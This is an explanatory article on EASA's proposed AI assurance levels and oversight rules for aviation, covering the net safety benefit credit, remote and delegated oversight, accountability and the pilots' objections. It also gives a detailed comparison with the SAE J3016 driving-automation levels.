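EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that its proposed rule, NPA 2025-07, still classifies systems by their authority and uses safety impact as a further criterion for adjusting assurance. The proposal also initially limits how critical an AI system may be and bars safety-related systems from learning during operation. Developers would instead retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change. Organisations would also have to define performance indicators and watch for deviations in service. Bailey reported that the proposal leaves room for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas.

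Proposed Issue 03 departs further from existing practice by introducing a "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally considered the harm a system could do by failing, and has given no credit for accidents it might prevent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* says the draft could lower the required assurance level by one for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The credit would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or lower the assurance level below a set minimum, and an EASA governance board would judge each case.

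The argument for the credit is that strict assurance can keep a useful warning system out of aircraft that now have none. But lowering the assurance level also weakens the evidence that the system works, and the claimed benefit depends on it working. An applicant would need good data from another source, such as the "shadow operations" suggested in the draft, in which a system runs alongside real operations to collect data. Good results there would still not show how crews behave once they rely on the system. The value of the credit will also depend on whether EASA applies its ceiling on criticality before or after the reduction.

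### Who oversees a Level 3 system

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the human monitor. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

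Remote oversight depends on the system alerting the operator. If the freighter's radio assistant mishears an altitude but assigns high confidence to the result, it won't send an alert. Delegated oversight could catch this mistake, for example with a second system that compares each readback with the controller's instruction. The second system would have to fail independently of the first, because two speech models trained on the same recordings may mishear the same words. It is debatable whether delegated oversight is human oversight, because people would design the second system and set its limits, but nobody would be watching when it acted.

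The need for explanations also changes with the level. In Issue 02, EASA expected a 3A operator to need enough information to override a decision, and saw no need for operational explanations at 3B, where there is no end user. Investigators would still need to reconstruct an accident, and with no pilot to interview, they would rely more on the recorded data on the system's behaviour that EXP-09 covers.

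### Responsibility and the pilots' objections

The levels describe who has authority to decide, but they don't establish who is accountable for the result. Issue 02 makes the applicant responsible for meeting the human factors objectives even when a supplier does the work, but this responsibility only covers compliance with the guidance. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists who remains responsible under advanced automation among the questions authorities might raise with applicants, but doesn't answer it. The FAA's roadmap is more definite on the principle. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it warns against treating AI as a person and places accountability with the system's designers and developers.

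Responsibility for an error can be unclear even at Level 2B. A pilot may hand the radio over to the AI assistant for an hour, take it back during a storm and then hand it over again. If the assistant accepts a wrong altitude during that time, investigators need to know who had the task and whether the pilot had a fair chance to notice. It would be hard to justify blaming the pilot for a decision that the design had hidden from them.

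The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical contexts. Levels 1A and 1B are compatible with that position. Level 2A may not be, because the system makes decisions that the pilot can override, and Level 2B directly conflicts with it.

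The association also considers black-box systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace their decisions. It wants AI to meet the same standards as other aircraft systems, and warns that a model outside its design conditions may produce a made-up answer without alerting the user.

In the same article, EASA stresses human oversight, explanations that help operators intervene safely, the limit on criticality and the ban on learning in operation, but it doesn't respond to the pilots directly. These measures address the worry about undetected errors. Under EXP-05 and EXP-19 in Issue 02, a system should monitor whether its inputs are within bounds, and the user should learn of unsafe conditions. The measures don't answer the objection to shared authority, since EASA built Level 2 around shared authority. The two sides may also disagree more about traceability than their wording suggests,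 since EASA uses learning assurance as a substitute for tracing behaviour to requirements.

The pilots' demands on data could also cause difficulty at 2B. The ECA wants data that pilots generate to be protected from punitive or commercial use, and any use to require their collective consent. Yet under HF-07 the system should detect a pilot's poor decisions, and EASA suggests voice stress as one sign that a decision may be too hasty. Such a system would routinely collect evidence about the pilot's performance. ET-03 requires compliance with data protection law, but airlines and pilots would still have to agree on who may see the recordings and whether an employer can use them in a disciplinary case.

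## How the EASA levels compare with SAE driving-automation levels

The best-known levels of automation are those for cars, numbered 0 to 5 in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Engineers usually call this document J3016. SAE, an engineering standards body, first issued it in 2014. Someone new to EASA's scale may well take "Level 2" to mean SAE's Level 2.

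SAE International published a new edition of *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) on 20 September. It still has six levels, but SAE rewrote the short description of each to make the differences clearer. Level 3, formerly described as "conditional driving automation", is now described as automated driving under defined conditions, with a human needed to drive after an alert or an evident malfunction. SAE warns that these descriptions are not the definitions. The definitions below are from the 2021 edition, so anyone drafting a contract or a rule should check them against the new text.

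### The terms behind SAE's levels

SAE International calls the moment-to-moment work of driving the dynamic driving task. It includes steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling, but not choosing the destination or route. A feature that drives a car by itself in motorway traffic jams performs the whole task, but only in its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for.

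The fallback is the response when the traffic clears or a radar fails. A person can perform it by driving on or by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. A system performs it by reaching this condition, for instance by parking on the shoulder with the hazard lights on.

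If the feature relies on a person for the fallback, that person is called the fallback-ready user. They must be qualified and able to drive, and must respond to a request to intervene or to an obvious failure such as a burst tyre. Until then, they don't have to watch the road.

| SAE level (2021 name) | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
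| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The SAE levels count only sustained automation. Automatic emergency braking acts for a moment and doesn't change the driver's job, so a car with no other automation is at Level 0. A car with conventional cruise control, which holds a speed without responding to traffic, is also at Level 0. SAE is equally strict about Level 4, so a feature that can usually park the car on the shoulder but sometimes needs the person to take over is Level 3.

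### Matching the two scales

SAE's levels depend on who performs the driving task, who handles the fallback and whether the domain is limited. EASA's depend on what the system does or decides and how much authority the person keeps. For example, a passenger in a Level 4 car might ask to take the wheel on a tight bend. According to SAE International, the car may delay the handover until the passenger is steering properly, and the delay doesn't affect its level. On EASA's scale the delay would matter, because a Level 2 user must be able to intervene.

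Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, draw a similar contrast between SAE's levels and an aircraft scale that runs up to Level 5. They see the driving levels as focused on speed and steering, whereas the aircraft levels rise with a system's awareness of its situation, from sensing, to identifying risks and suggesting responses, to acting independently.

The table below is an analytical comparison based on the definitions, not an official conversion.

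| EASA level | Nearest SAE level | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0 | SAE leaves information and warnings outside its taxonomy |
| 1B | 0 | Some 1B systems carry out what the user accepts |
| 2A | 1 or 2 | A 2A system may perform the whole task under supervision |
| 2B | None | SAE has no level for renegotiating tasks |
| 3A | 3 or 4 | The answer depends on who must handle the fallback |
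| 3B | 4 or 5, with no user | Some Level 4 vehicles have remote human help |

A blind-spot warning resembles EASA Level 1A, and a display that recommends a lane change resembles 1B. The driver still does all the driving, so a car with only these features is at SAE Level 0. But some SAE Level 0 features belong above EASA Level 1. Emergency braking triggered by a neural network is still SAE Level 0 because the intervention is momentary, but EASA's criteria point to 2A or higher because the system decides and acts.

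Level 1B is harder to match to an SAE level when the system carries out what the user accepts. In its radio frequency use case, EASA keeps the 1B classification even if the accepted frequency goes into the avionics automatically. Suppose a car suggests a lane change and handles the steering and speed once the driver agrees. That car is SAE Level 2 because it performs part of the driving task.

At EASA Level 2A, as at SAE Levels 1 and 2, a person can monitor the system and override it. An SAE Level 1 system controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system controls both, a distinction EASA doesn't make. A driver at SAE Level 2 also has to notice events that the system can't recognise. A 2A system could recognise all events itself, as long as the user can still monitor and override it.

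EASA Level 2B has no clear SAE counterpart. A driver can switch from one feature to another, but the manufacturer fixes how each feature divides the work between driver and car. SAE has no separate level for a car that detects that its driver is overloaded and offers to take over some of the tasks.

An operator who must take over a drone after an alert resembles SAE's fallback-ready user, who may also be outside the vehicle. If the drone can reach safety by itself and the operator can choose whether to step in, the arrangement is closer to SAE Level 4. The comparison is less useful in flight, because SAE's minimal risk condition is a stopped vehicle. A car may be able to stop on the shoulder within seconds, but an aeroplane has to keep flying safely until it can land.

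A driverless taxi shows why 3B doesn't match Level 4 exactly. Its passengers don't work with the system, so they aren't end users in EASA's sense, and a taxi that never consults anyone resembles 3B. But SAE allows remote assistants at Level 4. In one of its examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and an assistant looks through the car's cameras and tells it that the object is an empty bag. The car still does all the driving, so it stays at Level 4. On EASA's scale, the assistant might count as an end user, which would make the system 3A.

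The same level number means different things on the two scales. An SAE Level 1 car can steer by itself, while an EASA Level 1 aircraft system mainly informs or suggests. At SAE Level 3, a person has to be ready to drive, but at EASA Level 3B nobody is there to take over.

### Technology, domains and purpose

SAE classifies a driving feature the same way whether its software uses a neural network or hand-written rules. A conventional autopilot has no EASA level, but it would get one if engineers replaced a component with a learned model, even if it flew exactly as before.

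A single car can have features at several SAE levels, such as adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a supervised motorway feature at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. The SAE level that applies at a given moment is that of the feature in use, whereas a system's EASA level is static and reflects its highest capability.

SAE International acknowledges that its scale combines two independent questions, who drives and in what conditions, for simplicity. As a result, a higher level can be easier to build than a lower one. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is harder to build. EASA expects applicants to define the operating conditions but doesn't use them to set the level, so limiting a 3B system to one airfield wouldn't change its level.

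The two organisations also use "operational design domain" differently. SAE uses it for the conditions in which a whole driving feature is designed to work. EASA calls the conditions for a whole system the "operational domain", and uses "operational design domain" for the more detailed description of the conditions for the part that contains the model.

SAE's levels are descriptive. The manufacturer assigns a level according to its design intent, and SAE says that no set of tests can conclusively verify that level. SAE also says that falling short of Level 4 does not imply that a feature is unsafe or non-compliant. EASA's levels, by contrast, help select assurance objectives, so an applicant who chooses too low a level may leave out necessary work.

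SAE calls its levels technical rather than legal. EASA goes further in Issue 02 and assumes that the end user remains accountable for the operation throughout Level 2. It expects the transfer of authority at Level 3 to require reassessing accountability. The Level 2 assumption is only guidance and doesn't settle who would be liable in court.

### A motorway feature and a taxiing aircraft

A feature that handles steering and speed on a motorway while the driver watches the road is SAE Level 2. EASA doesn't regulate cars, but if the feature used machine learning, EASA's criteria would suggest Level 2A, because the driver can monitor and override it.

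In a second version, the driver can read until the car signals them to take over, which is SAE Level 3 and resembles EASA's 3A. In a third, the driver can sleep. The car gives an alert before the motorway ends and, if nobody responds, reaches a minimal risk condition by itself, so it is SAE Level 4. Its EASA level is less certain, because the sleeper receives an alert and may take over, as at 3A, but nobody has to keep the car safe, which is closer to 3B. EASA's rule for doubtful cases would make it 3B. If one system offered all three versions, its SAE level would depend on the version in use, but its EASA level would always be 3B.

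EASA describes an experimental Boeing system that taxis an aircraft. It receives a taxi clearance by radio, reads it back, plans a route and moves the aircraft, for example from the gate to the runway. It detects obstacles with lidar, which measures distance using laser light, and then stops, follows them or steers around them. The pilot monitors the system instead of steering. The crew can change the route, override the system or disconnect it at any time, which fits Level 2A.

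J3016 covers only road vehicles, so the taxiing system has no official SAE level, but SAE's reasoning can still be applied. The system steers, controls speed and responds to obstacles, so its closest level depends on why the crew is watching. If the designers rely on the pilots to catch what the system misses, it resembles Level 2. If they intend the finished product to work unsupervised and the pilots are there only for the trials, it belongs at Level 3 or above, because under SAE's rules a test driver doesn't lower a feature's level. Boeing's concept makes monitoring part of the crew's normal job, so Level 2 seems the better fit.

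A later 3A version, which let both pilots work through checklists until an alert sounded, would resemble SAE Level 3 if a pilot had to take over, or Level 4 if the aircraft could always reach a safe stop by itself. Always reaching a safe stop is hard even on the ground, because an aircraft stopped on an active runway is in the path of the next landing.

### Can the person take over?

SAE Level 3 depends on a person to take over driving when the system requests it, but allows that person to stop watching the road. SAE International distinguishes monitoring from being receptive, noting that people can notice a fire alarm without having monitored it. However, a driver who looks up from a book has to understand the traffic before responding usefully. SAE expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after its request, but sets no exact figure. At 120 km/h, a car travels about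 170 metres in five seconds.

The level doesn't show whether people can manage this, because SAE defines roles by the system's design, not by how well anyone performs them. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user, and the feature is still Level 3. SAE does describe monitoring the user as a countermeasure to misuse and over-reliance, useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3. It also notes that a car may have a separate function that stops it in its lane if nobody responds.

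The takeover problem applies most directly to EASA's Level 3A, where the user's authority depends on an alert. An operator responsible for several aircraft would have to work out which one needs help, and why, before acting. The problem also arises at lower levels, since a 2A user has to stay attentive to a system that may rarely make mistakes. EASA lists complacency and over-reliance as risks even for the 1B radio assistant. Its human factors objectives at least give applicants a reason to examine what users can do, which an SAE level alone does not.

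### Levels as a shared vocabulary

J3016 has also attracted criticism for its wording. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) complained that people often cite the levels wrongly, and called the minimal risk condition ambiguous. Under the 2021 definitions, if a Level 4 system stops a car in its lane after a fault, the car may be in a minimal risk condition. If the system has failed completely and another part of the car stops it in the same place, SAE calls that a failure mitigation strategy instead, although the danger from traffic behind could be identical. EASA doesn't use the minimal risk condition to set its levels, but its definition of safeguarded oversight has a related gap, since it doesn't specify what safe state an override should achieve.

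*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE levels. It found that people use them when buying cars, and that companies and policymakers use them to communicate. But the taxonomy didn't match these groups' understanding, and its topics didn't match their needs. The mismatch in understanding is probably smaller for EASA, whose main readers are applicants and certification specialists. The mismatch with users' needs still applies, because a pilot can't tell from an AI level how reliable a system is or how much time there will be to react.

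People usually defend levels by saying that everyone needs common terms. Kim and colleagues found that specialised vocabulary makes communication more efficient, and concluded that it is difficult to propose a clearly better taxonomy. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, credits the standard with giving engineers common terms and later expanding to recognise human roles. Baker and Phillips propose six levels for spacecraft partly to help explain autonomy to lawmakers and the public.

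Yet Baker and Phillips also regard autonomy as a continuous scale, and note that existing levels don't explicitly account for the complexity of the system, its environment or its tasks. EASA's levels don't either, so a tool that tunes a radio and a system that taxis an airliner can both be 2A. The assurance level would reflect how severe a failure of each could be, but not how difficult its task is.

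SAE says that its levels are categories rather than ranks, and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. This is less true of EASA's levels, because EASA based them on the industry's expected progress from assistance to teaming to autonomy and attaches more objectives to the higher ones. Unclear boundaries also matter more on EASA's scale. Classifying a system as 2B rather than 2A may require the applicant to design and justify a whole set of extra capabilities, whereas J3016 itself requires nothing different of a manufacturer whose car is at SAE Level 3 rather than Level 2.
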